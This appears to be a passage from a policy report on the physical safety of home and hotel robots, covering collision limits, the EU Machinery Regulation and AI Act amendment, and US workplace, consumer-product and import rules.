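The best argument for robots like NEO is that a light, soft body makes safety in the home more manageable. A maker can choose the robot's weight and stiffness before it leaves the factory, even though nobody can list everything an owner will ask it to do. Under the ISO/TS 15066 formula, an arm with 3 kg of moving parts and nothing in its hand could hit an adult's chest at about 1.5 m/s without exceeding the limit, twice the speed allowed for the heavier, loaded arm in the earlier example. A joint that yields also makes it easier for a trapped person to push the arm away.

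This works less well once the robot picks something up or walks. The same arm would have to slow to about 0.64 m/s if it held 8 kg. If NEO walked into someone's chest at 1.4 m/s as a single rigid mass of 30 kg, the formula gives a force of about 920 N, more than three times the 280 N limit. Padding would have to compress by about 11 centimetres to bring the force down to the limit, and a humanoid slim enough for household doorways has little room for that. A real collision would probably be milder, because NEO's joints give way and it might brake in time.

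A soft body does almost nothing about hot liquids and blades, which can injure someone at forces far below every contact limit.

Falls are also still dangerous. NEO would release 250 joules in a fall, about as much as the 35 kg robot in the earlier example. A fall down a staircase 2.5 metres high would release about 740 joules, and somebody might be standing at the bottom. Cutting the power doesn't help. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) argues that stopping a balancing robot can itself create a hazard.

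A robot can also hurt someone by blocking their way. If NEO's battery runs out in a narrow hallway during a fire, a healthy adult can drag it aside because it weighs only 30 kg, but someone with a walking frame may be unable to get past. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has a clause on moving a robot in an emergency. A maker could also add handles and have the robot park away from exits before its battery runs low.

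Makers can reduce most of these dangers by limiting what the robot does. It could carry only cups with lids, never handle knives and stay on one floor. A healthy couple who want their laundry folded would barely notice these limits, but a robot that can't bring a cup of tea upstairs is much less useful to someone with shaky hands who lives alone. The pressure to lift the restrictions will therefore be strongest in the homes where an accident would do the most harm.

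## European rules for placing a robot on the market

A company that sells a machine in the European Union has to put the letters CE on it. By doing so, the company declares that the machine meets EU safety law, and it takes responsibility if the declaration is wrong. For most machines, nobody outside the company checks the declaration before the first sale. From 20 January 2027, the main law for robots will be the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It replaces a directive from 2006 and adds rules on machine learning.

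One example is a hotel robot with wheels, two arms and a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Staff can ask it to fetch towels, load a dishwasher or bring a guest tea. A separate safety controller limits the speed of the arms and stops the robot when a laser scanner detects someone too close.

### Which robots the Regulation covers

The Regulation defines a machine as a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined together "for a specific application". This probably covers a generalist robot, even though it has no single application, because its maker must still describe an intended use, such as moving objects of up to 5 kg inside hotels. The definition also includes machines that lack only the software for their maker's intended application.

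Whether the Regulation covers home robots is less certain. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. A robot sold to fold laundry and wash dishes looks a lot like a household appliance. If the exclusion applies, the maker still has a general duty under the radio rules to make the robot safe, but does not have to meet the Regulation's detailed requirements on moving parts, autonomy and machine learning. The same robot sold to a hotel would have to meet them, even though a hotel has trained staff and a home may have toddlers.

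The Regulation also excludes machines specially built for temporary use in research laboratories. A company may show a non-compliant robot at a trade fair, as long as a visible sign states that it doesn't comply and people at the demonstration have adequate protection. The kicks and collisions at shows in China are a reason for organisers to take the protection requirement seriously.

### What the maker has to show

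The maker begins with a risk assessment, which follows the same steps as ISO 12100. If the robot has "self-evolving behaviour" and works with varying levels of autonomy, the Regulation also requires the assessment to include hazards from changes in the robot's behaviour that the maker intends and can foresee at the time of sale.

The maker then has to meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III. These are the ones that matter most for a generalist robot.

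| Subject | What the maker has to ensure | What this means for the hotel robot |
|---|---|---|
| Control logic | Errors in the logic don't lead to hazardous situations | The VLA will make errors, so other measures have to make them harmless |
| Task and space | A self-evolving, autonomous machine doesn't act "beyond its defined task and movement space" | A map can limit the space, but the task is much harder to limit |
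| Correction | People can correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe | Staff need a way to intervene in the middle of a task |
| Communication | Where relevant, such a machine responds suitably to people's words and gestures, and tells operators what it will do and why | A VLA outputs movements, and any reasons it gives may not be the real ones |
| Records | Such a machine's safety software can record data on its safety-related decisions, kept for one year | Investigators could tell a person the robot missed from a stop that came too late |
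| Contact | The design prevents contact that could cause accidents, or guards and protective devices deal with the remaining risk | Force limits and safe distances do most of the work |
| Loss of power | A power cut creates no hazard, and the machine doesn't drop what it holds | The gripper has to hold a teapot without electricity |

The limit on the task seems to require that somebody can define the task before the sale. If the maker defines it as "handling objects in hotels", almost nothing the VLA does will count as a breach. If the maker lists 40 tasks instead, something has to check which of them the robot is doing, and the robot loses much of its generality.

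The requirement on logic errors covers only errors that lead to hazardous situations, so a maker whose learned controller still makes errors can meet it with a safety layer that makes them harmless. Annex III also has a general clause for objectives that the state of the art cannot yet meet, which requires the maker to come as close to them as possible. The clause is sensible, but it lets a maker argue that no VLA can yet recognise boiling tea reliably. An inspector could answer that the state of the art already includes simpler protections, such as cups with lids.

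The power requirement is harder for a two-legged robot to meet, because the robot may collapse when its battery fails. The rules for emergency stops suit it better, because they require the stop to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and allow it to trigger protective movements, such as sitting down.

The maker keeps the evidence for all this, including the risk assessment and test results, in a technical file for at least ten years. Authorities can request the source code or programming logic in the file if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand, which doesn't describe the billions of parameters in a VLA. An inspector could read all the code that runs the network and learn very little about when the robot will hand someone a knife, so the test results would probably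 be more useful.

Advertising gets less attention. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) contains advice agreed by the organisations that assess machinery. One sheet advises that an assessor need not check emission figures in sales literature, because it isn't part of the technical file. A promotional video of the hotel robot frying an egg would presumably be outside the file too, even if the manual forbids cooking. The video would still be good evidence that the maker could have foreseen someone asking the robot to fry an egg.

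### When an outside body has to assess the robot

The product list in Annex I determines whether a maker can assess its own robot. Part A lists six categories that require outside assessment, including vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. Part B lists 19 categories, such as chainsaws and metal presses, whose makers can declare conformity themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Makers of all other products declare conformity themselves. Robots aren't on either list as a category, so the hotel robot's maker would normally sign its own declaration.

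Points 5 and 6 of Part A are the exception. Point 5 covers separately sold safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Point 6 covers the same kind of system when a maker builds it into a machine. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised for this work, must examine the system. It can examine a sample design, approve the maker's whole quality system or check each unit. A design certificate lasts at most five years.

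Point 6 applies only to a system that uses machine learning, has self-evolving behaviour and ensures a safety function. The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. The VLA in the hotel robot doesn't ensure a safety function, because fetching towels isn't a protective measure. The laser scanner and the speed limit are protective measures, but they don't use machine learning. The maker could therefore replace the whole VLA with a different one, and the Regulation would not require a notified body to examine either model.

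If the maker replaces the scanner with a neural network that detects people, point 6 may apply, because that network ensures a safety function. But according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, the notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the complete machine. Nobody outside the company has to examine the VLA, the gripper or the teapot. The notified body's number still appears after the CE mark, so a buyer could easily think the body had examined the whole robot.

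A good argument for this arrangement is that a working speed limit protects people whatever the VLA does, so outside experts should concentrate on the parts that safety depends on. Examining the VLA too would take a lot of time and might not produce much certainty, as the calculation of three million test hours shows.

The argument is weaker for semantic hazards. If the risk assessment finds that hot tea could scald a guest's child, the maker could fit the robot with a holder for lidded cups, which involves no machine learning, or train the VLA to keep hot drinks away from children. If the maker relies on that training in the technical file to reduce the risk, the trained behaviour serves as a protective measure and looks like a safety function, so a notified body may have to examine it. If the maker gives the VLA the same training but leaves it out of the file and prints a warning in the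 manual, the maker may avoid outside assessment. This gives the maker a reason not to document how much it relies on the model.

This doesn't exempt the maker from Annex III. A warning is the last resort in the Regulation's order of measures. Authorities can act against a robot that fails the requirements, but they would normally do so after it was on sale, when the child may already have been burned.

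### Two readings of "self-evolving"

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning after the sale, while the broad reading also covers systems that gained their abilities through training but whose parameters no longer change. Intertek (2025) points out that the vast majority of deployed AI systems are of the second kind, and argues that how a system gained its capability matters more under the Regulation than when it learned. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it has a commercial interest in the broad reading.

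For the hotel robot, the choice of reading could decide whether a notified body is involved at all.

| What detects people and stops the robot | Outside assessment if frozen networks count | Outside assessment if only networks that keep learning count |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner with fixed rules | None | None |
| Built-in network, frozen before the sale | Yes, for the detector | None |
| Built-in network that keeps learning in the hotel | Yes, for the detector | Yes, for the detector |
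| The VLA itself, frozen, with no separate safety system | Yes, for the VLA | None |

The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, because something that no longer changes isn't evolving. The passage on risk assessment refers to evolution during the machine's life, and Annex III mentions a "learning phase" of the machine itself.

But under the narrow reading, the compulsory assessment would mainly cover systems that makers can hardly sell anyway. Annex III already forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules while learning if the change could be hazardous, and a person detector that retrains itself in a hotel would have trouble meeting that condition. A frozen network is also just as difficult to inspect as one that keeps learning. And under the narrow reading, a robot whose only protection is its own VLA would need no outside assessment, although it would probably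 fail Annex III for other reasons.

The broad reading therefore seems closer to the rule's purpose, but a court could reasonably disagree. A cautious maker whose robot detects people using machine learning should plan for assessment by a notified body.

The choice between the broad and narrow readings matters even for a VLA with no safety function, because the requirements in Annex III on task, movement space, correction and communication apply to self-evolving machines in general. The hotel robot has to meet them only on the broad reading.

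The European Commission has published no settled interpretation. It is preparing a guide to the Regulation with national authorities, industry, unions and others, and one drafting subgroup is working on AI in safety functions. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) described a "wide variety of positions" among its experts, so the subgroup's leader wrote a base text for the others to comment on. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that four chapters of the guide, on cybersecurity, seat belts, vibration and overhead power lines, were published in October. The drafting group had still not fully approved the AI text, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished.

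The complete guide is due by the end of 2026. Even if it arrives on time, makers will have only a few weeks to use it before the Regulation applies. The Commission confirmed to its machinery experts in April that the guide would not be binding (European Commission, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026).

### When an update makes a new machine

A robot maker may want to install a new VLA every month. Under the Regulation, a change after the sale is a "substantial modification" only if it meets all of these conditions:

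- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the duties of a manufacturer and must assess the machine's conformity again. For example, if a contractor retrains the hotel robot to carve meat, and the new knife hazard requires a sensor connected to the safety controller, the contractor legally becomes the robot's manufacturer. A private owner who makes such a modification to their own robot for their own use is exempt.

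The maker's own monthly updates usually won't meet the first condition, because the maker planned them. But under the Regulation, a machine's lifetime includes the digital changes its maker foresees, and the maker has to design for safety throughout that lifetime. The maker should therefore have assessed the updates before the first sale. That is practical for a bug fix but close to impossible for an ability that nobody has thought of yet. If the maker announced only "regular improvements" and an update teaches the robot to use a stove, it is unclear whether the maker foresaw that change. The subgroup writing this part of the guide had held two meetings by April and reported slow progress.

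The last condition also excludes some updates that make a robot more dangerous. An update might make the robot worse at keeping hot drinks away from children. If the only remedy is better training, the update requires no guard, protective device or stability measure, so it isn't a substantial modification and doesn't trigger a new conformity assessment. The maker still has to correct the robot if it no longer meets Annex III.

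Authorities will at least be able to find out which software was running. The robot has to identify the software it needs to operate safely, collect evidence of changes to that software, and keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. These records would have helped with several of the accidents described earlier, where nobody outside the company knows what was controlling the robot.

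### Standards that count as proof

A maker can choose how to show that its robot meets the legal requirements, but harmonised standards make this easier. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that products following it meet the legal requirements it covers.

In September 2026, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) cited the European editions of both parts of ISO 10218:2025, the industrial robot standard. But it listed them under the old directive, and on 20 January 2027 it repeals that list, so the citation lasts about four and a half months. It is unconfirmed whether the European Commission has cited them under the new Regulation.

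The European Commission asked the European standards bodies for new and revised standards in January 2025 (*Commission Implementing Decision of 20.1.2025 on a standardisation request*, 2025). By April 2026 a review of about 670 existing standards was nearly complete. The Commission plans to carry them over, with restrictions where they don't cover new requirements such as those on AI. ISO 10218 seems likely to get such a restriction because it has no requirements for machine learning. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that a separate request for standards on AI in machinery is also envisaged.

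A missing citation wouldn't force the hotel robot's maker to hire a notified body, because its robot is on neither list in Annex I. The maker would instead have to show that the robot meets each requirement. A large company can afford this, but a small one may follow ISO 10218 and hope that inspectors accept it, even though the standard excludes places open to the public, such as hotels.

A dispute over ISO 12100 could matter more for robots without barriers. In April, France told the Commission's experts that the revised draft allows alternatives when fixed or interlocked guards aren't practical, which appears to conflict with the Regulation's rules on physical guards. Some participants replied that guards shouldn't be the only acceptable solution. The group agreed that the draft needed improvement. If the group settles on a strict view of guards, makers of robots that hand things to people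 will have trouble relying on the standard.

### The July 2026 amendment

The Machinery Regulation was meant to work alongside other EU laws on AI in machines. One is the AI Act of 2024, which sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, suitable training data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the product laws listed in the Act's Annex I require an outside body to assess the product. The Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of that annex. Only a few of its provisions apply directly to products covered by Section B, and lawmakers are supposed to write the rest into the product laws.

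*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It took effect on 27 July 2026. The Commission must now add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after the sale and reports of serious incidents. The incident reports would be especially useful because so little is known about accidents with learned controllers. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has drafted any of these acts.

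The amendment also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The preamble excludes AI meant solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or better performance. The hotel robot's VLA would fall outside the safety-function part of the definition.

But the amendment kept the second part of the definition, under which a component is also a safety component if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety. A VLA that swings an arm into a guest arguably qualifies. The Machinery Regulation's own definition lacks this second part and covers only parts that are meant for a safety function, sold separately and not needed for the machine to work.

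The AI requirements that the Commission will add through delegated acts probably won't apply to the hotel robot's VLA. They cover only high-risk AI, and AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs outside assessment. A robot with a laser scanner doesn't, so its VLA isn't subject to assessment by a notified body under the Machinery Regulation or to the new AI requirements. A robot with a learned person detector is harder to classify, because the detector needs outside assessment, while the VLA is a separate part that can still hurt people. The Commission could settle this in the delegated acts.

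### January 2027 to August 2028

For just over 18 months, the hotel robot's maker will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation but not the new AI requirements.

| Period | Machinery law | High-risk requirements for AI in machines |
|---|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The 2006 directive | None in force |
| 20 January 2027 to 1 August 2028 | The full Machinery Regulation, including points 5 and 6 | None, unless the Commission's delegated acts apply early |
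| From 2 August 2028 | The Machinery Regulation with an expanded Annex III | Through Annex III, for high-risk AI only |

During the middle period, the maker must do everything described above, from the risk assessment to the software log, and needs a notified body if a learned system ensures a safety function. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) concluded that the amendment brings no immediate new obligations for machinery in general. Robots that comply with the old directive and are on the market by 19 January 2027 can stay on sale. A certificate issued under the old directive remains valid until it expires, but the maker may need a supplementary one covering AI or cybersecurity.

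The same amendment that moved machinery to Section B also postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028, because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The requirements therefore wouldn't have applied to machines during this period even if machinery had not been moved.

### Double regulation or a gap

Industry argues that a maker of one robot shouldn't have to satisfy two laws on the same subject. Without the change, the maker of a learned person detector would have had to keep logs, manage risks and write documentation under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, with different wording and standards. BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* describes the amendment as resolving this double regulation. It also cites a European Investment Bank report in which 62% of EU firms named fragmented rules and compliance as major barriers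 to investment and expansion. That figure covers regulation of every kind, so it is weak evidence of what robot makers would have saved.

Both sides can cite the amendment's preamble. It justifies the move on the grounds that the two laws might overlap, but a few paragraphs earlier it describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them" and lists provisions that already let companies combine the paperwork. The duplication was probably real but smaller than the phrase "double regulation" suggests. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, notes that the proposal came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

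The case against the change is that it replaced existing legal requirements with a promise that the Commission will write new ones. If the Commission misses the deadline, the AI Act's requirements won't apply to machines in the meantime, because machinery is no longer in Section A. Parliament or the Council can also block a delegated act within two months, or four if they extend the period.

A person detector trained mostly on standing adults may miss a child on the floor or someone in a wheelchair. The AI Act specifically requires training data to suit the people and places where a system will be used. Until the delegated acts apply, a notified body would have to infer this requirement from the general one that control systems be safe. A good notified body would probably do so, but another might accept a detector because its average score is high.

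On balance, one set of rules for machinery is easier to follow, and the deadline limits the damage if the Commission meets it. But the amendment changes little for the vision-language-action (VLA) model. A model that only moves the robot would probably have fallen outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements under the old arrangement too, because its robot didn't need outside assessment.

### Adding robots to the list

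The most direct remedy would be for the Commission to add generalist robots to the list in Annex I, which it can do by delegated act. It decides by weighing the likelihood and severity of harm from a type of machine, partly using accident data from member states. Those data were due in July 2025, but nine countries still hadn't sent theirs that November, according to *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting*, an account by the construction-equipment trade association CECE.

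The Commission was due to report on the list to Parliament and the Council by 20 July 2026, but the report's publication is unconfirmed. In April the contractor was still surveying manufacturers and notified bodies, and the data mainly covered accidents at work. The contractor had tried to include accidents elsewhere, but the European injury database had an incompatible structure, so the figures would probably omit, for example, a child hurt by a robot in a hotel lobby.

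The Commission can add a type of machine to Part A without a long record of injuries. If the machine has a serious inherent risk, either a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology is enough. Generalist robots could plausibly meet both conditions, particularly those with legs, since ISO 25785-1 is unfinished. Any member state can also raise a concern about a missing category, and the Commission then has to assess it immediately. For home robots, the Commission would first have to decide whether they are household appliances, because Annex I can cover only products that fall within the Regulation.

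## United States rules and proposals

No federal agency in the United States checks that a robot is physically safe before a company sells it, except for medical robots, most of which need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A robot with Wi-Fi also needs an authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), but that concerns its radio and, since July 2026, its country of origin. Otherwise the rules depend on where the robot works. Employers must protect their staff from robots, and makers of home robots must report dangerous defects and correct them.

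### At work

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots, so its inspectors use general rules. The broadest is the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To win a case under this clause, OSHA must prove that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it was likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it.

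Suppose a warehouse lets staff walk beside an arm run by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, with no fence and no sensor to detect people. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218, makes it difficult for the employer to claim that nobody knew the arm could swing into the aisle. According to ANSI, regulators and auditors use the standard as a reference point in inspections. Part 3 is for companies that use robots, so the warehouse can't easily claim that the standard was only for manufacturers. The 2025 edition also accepts sensors and scanners as safeguards, so OSHA can point to them as a feasible alternative to a fence.

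R15.06 is still voluntary, so OSHA can't fine an employer merely for departing from it. The employer may have protected people in another way. The standard is also less useful for a two-legged robot that might fall on someone, because ISO hasn't finished its standard for such robots. The robot's manual may be better evidence in that case. If the manufacturer tells customers in the manual to keep people behind a barrier, an employer who removes the barrier can hardly deny knowing about the danger.

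The machine-guarding rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, is more specific. It requires employers to guard against hazards such as rotating parts, places where a machine can draw in a hand, and the point where the machine does its work. Acceptable guards include barriers and electronic safety devices. The rule clearly applies to a gripper that can crush fingers, but less clearly to an arm that moves unexpectedly. In *Perez v. Loren Cook* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the rule didn't apply when a lathe threw a 12-pound workpiece and killed its operator, because the rule covers the hazards of routine operation and not catastrophic failures. An employer could argue that a wild swing by a VLA-controlled arm is a failure of that kind. OSHA's best answer would be that a VLA constantly generates new movements, so unexpected ones are part of its routine operation.

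In 2025 the maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550, less than the price of one NEO robot. The maximum for a wilful or repeated violation was about ten times that.

OSHA's electrical rules come closest to requiring approval before a robot is used at work. Employers usually show that equipment is acceptable by buying a model that a recognised private laboratory has certified, or by having a laboratory inspect the machine on site, as happened with Digit.

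### Which injuries somebody has to report

Ingold, an AI governance specialist, suggests in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (2026) that OSHA's eight-hour deadline for reporting deaths could be one template for robot rules. The OSHA requirement is among the existing federal duties most likely to apply to a robot accident.

| Who reports, and to whom | What triggers the report | Deadline |
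|---|---|---|
| Employer to OSHA | An employee dies | 8 hours |
| Employer to OSHA | An employee is admitted to hospital, has an amputation or loses an eye | 24 hours |
| Maker, importer, distributor or retailer to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Information reasonably suggests a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours, after up to ten working days to investigate |

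An employer normally doesn't have to call OSHA about a broken wrist that needs no hospital stay. Federal law also doesn't require a call about a near miss, such as the punch that allegedly gashed Figure's refrigerator.

A different weakness of the CPSC rule is that the company has to judge whether its own product is dangerous. If a robot follows an instruction and puts hot tea beside a toddler, the maker may blame the owner. The phrase "unreasonable risk" arguably covers the accident even if the robot wasn't broken. But the maker can't report an accident it hasn't heard about, and the owner has no duty to tell anyone.

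Some accidents could fall outside both agencies' authority. KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* describes Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company that sends humanoids to clean homes for $30 an hour while remote operators supervise them. If a robot injured a resident, OSHA's duty wouldn't apply, because the resident isn't an employee. It is unclear whether a robot that a company owns and sends out by the hour counts as a consumer product.

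### At home

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a company to repair, replace or refund a product that presents a substantial hazard, though most companies agree to a recall without an order. For a robot, the repair could be a software update that reaches every home overnight. In urgent cases, the agency can go to court to stop sales.

The CPSC can also write mandatory standards, but Ingold found in March 2026 that it had completed none for home robots that use AI. The law requires the CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard instead if that standard would adequately reduce the risk and most companies are likely to follow it. UL 3300, the voluntary standard for service robots, could therefore delay a mandatory rule for home humanoids, even though it is unclear how well UL 3300 fits them.

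CPSC's *CHE-US Recalls Magnetic Robot Toys Due to Risk of Serious Injury* shows why a mandatory standard helps. The toys are magnetic stick figures that a child could swallow, and they violate the mandatory toy standard, so the agency could cite a written limit. To force a recall of a humanoid, the agency would have to prove that a defect creates a substantial hazard. If the robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model made a dangerous decision once in 50,000 tasks, the agency and the company could argue for years over whether that was a defect.

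The agency may also be too weak for such a dispute. It is supposed to have five commissioners, but President Trump removed three in May 2025 and another left that August, which left one. The statute requires at least two for a quorum, so a company facing a contested order would have obvious grounds to challenge it. It is unconfirmed whether new commissioners have joined since.

The CPSC can still penalise companies. In 2026 it announced that Johnson Health Tech Trading would pay $16.875 million for failing to immediately report a fall hazard in its treadmills. A penalty of that size is a much greater concern for a robot start-up than an OSHA fine. The agency doesn't appear to have recalled a generalist robot or penalised its maker, but so few of these robots are in homes that this is little evidence that they are safe.

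### Measures about foreign suppliers

Most federal action on robots in 2026 has been about China. On 28 July the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which bars new models from getting the authorisation they need for sale. According to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, the definition includes humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots. The Department of War can exempt a robot or a class of robots.

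The government's stated reasons for the listing are supply chains and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is relevant to injury because the government warns that attackers could "remotely commandeer the robots", and a hijacked robot could hit someone. But the listing depends on where a company produces the robot and involves no test of its security, so an American robot can still get an authorisation if it is poorly protected, and a Japanese robot needs an exemption even if its security is good.

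The listing could make some robots less safe in the long run. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that, until at least 1 January 2029, robots with an existing authorisation can receive updates that reduce harm to consumers. If the FCC then let that permission lapse, a maker could know about a dangerous fault in its robots and not be allowed to issue an update that fixes it.

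Several bills in Congress have similar aims. The GUARD Act, from Representatives John Moolenaar, Jay Obernolte and Jennifer McClellan, would require security agencies to review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other designated adversaries. IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026) reports that any robot the agencies don't review within a year would automatically face restrictions. A House subcommittee examined the bill in July, days before the FCC did much of what the bill proposes.

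Other bills would restrict government use of foreign robots. The Humanoid ROBOT Act would stop federal agencies and their contractors from using humanoids developed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea (Office of Senator Bill Cassidy, *Cassidy Introduces Legislation to Protect Americans from Foreign Robots*, 2025). In March 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer planned a similar ban on Chinese humanoids (Reuters, *US lawmakers to introduce bill to ban government use of Chinese robots*, 2026). In July, the House passed a bill barring the military from using Chinese robots (Chen, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, 2026). Final passage of any of these bills is unconfirmed.

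The most recent federal measure is The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), a presidential proclamation of 28 October that orders trade negotiations. EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026) reports that the proclamation sets no new duty and gives officials 180 days to report progress, a period that ends in late April 2027.

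None of these measures limits how hard a robot may hit someone or specifies how it must stop. They will probably affect injuries mainly by keeping robots out of the country. Unitree's R1 costs $4,900, about a quarter of NEO's price, and fewer cheap humanoids in American homes would mean fewer accidents for a while, whether or not Congress intended that.

### Proposals about injury

The *Artificial Intelligence Physical Systems Coordination Act of 2026* is the federal bill closest to this subject. Senators Tim Sheehy and Andy Kim introduced it on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would require the director of NIST, the federal standards institute, to set up a working group on "compound risks" from AI physical systems. The group could help agree on tests or on what an accident report should contain, but it wouldn't stop an unsafe robot from going on sale. Any later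 action on the bill is unconfirmed.

The National Commission on Robotics Act is more about competition than safety. Senators Todd Young, Dave McCormick and John Hickenlooper introduced it in June, and House members have their own version. According to Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan robotics bill to develop U.S. leadership strategy* (2026), the commission would assess American competitiveness and recommend policies. It could take up safety, but the sponsors' summary doesn't make that a priority. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International told The Robot Report that the country could benefit from a national strategy covering research, workforce, standards and deployment. It is unconfirmed whether the White House has since adopted one.

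States have done little about robot accidents. A Massachusetts bill from Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and Senator Michael Moore deals with people who misuse robots, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). It would not cover a robot that scalds its owner by mistake. The formal session ended on 31 July, and the bill's outcome is unconfirmed.

The most concrete local proposal comes from San Mateo County, California. In August its supervisors told staff to draft a permit system for commercial humanoids, and ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) lists emergency kill switches among the requirements. In September they voted 4–0 to advance permit rules for businesses that use autonomous, AI-controlled robots, as The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026) reports. The rules would apply only in unincorporated areas,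 not in the county's cities. Final adoption is unconfirmed.

Ray Mueller, the supervisor behind the plan, told KQED that permit data would help the county assess fires, other safety problems and job losses. He said he didn't intend to put guardrails on the technology. The fees would help pay for the response to battery fires. A register of which robots work where would still be useful, because nobody has one. For two-legged robots, the ordinance should require a controlled stop instead of a switch that just cuts the power.

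The county also moved from "humanoid" to a broader term, which makes sense for safety because a wheeled robot can spill boiling water as easily as one with legs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) warns that a loose definition can cover robot vacuums, while a narrow one can exempt a machine with the same weaknesses as a humanoid just because it has wheels.

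Ingold's proposal is the most complete. It sorts robots into four tiers by physical capability and autonomy, from smart speakers up to humanoids that care for children or the elderly. Makers would have to report injuries, near misses and unexpected autonomous behaviour, and riskier robots would need an assessment before sale. One agency, perhaps a new National Robotics Safety Board, would be accountable for the whole system. The tiers need work. A robot arm that is controlled by a learned model and bolted to a kitchen counter fits none of them, since the high-risk tiers cover mobile robots and humanoids. A home humanoid would also move up a tier whenever it looked after children.

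### The crash-reporting order for automated cars

American regulators already have a reporting system for machines that act on learned perception. In 2021 NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, issued Standing General Order 2021-01 to companies that make or operate automated vehicles and advanced driver-assistance systems. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a company must currently report a crash on a public road if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an airbag, among other outcomes.

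NHTSA argues that timely reports can reveal crash patterns that point to a defect. The order also lets the agency punish concealment. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. The case also shows the order's main weakness, that companies write their own crash reports. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticizes the 2025 amendment for doing too little about under-reporting.

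That amendment kept the basic structure but eased several duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. One sensible change is that several companies no longer have to report the same crash. William Marsh, who runs Robo Shepherd, would ease the duties further. In *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01* (2026), he objects that "crash" includes events a manufacturer can't influence. He has a point, but the data would be much less useful if companies reported only the accidents they considered their fault, so it is better to collect reports of every crash and record who was moving.

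The order requires companies to report crashes but not the distance their fleets drive, so its data can't be used to calculate a crash rate. A robot version should also require makers to report hours of use near people. If one maker reports ten injuries in a million hours and another reports three in 50,000 hours, the second has fewer injuries but six times the injury rate.

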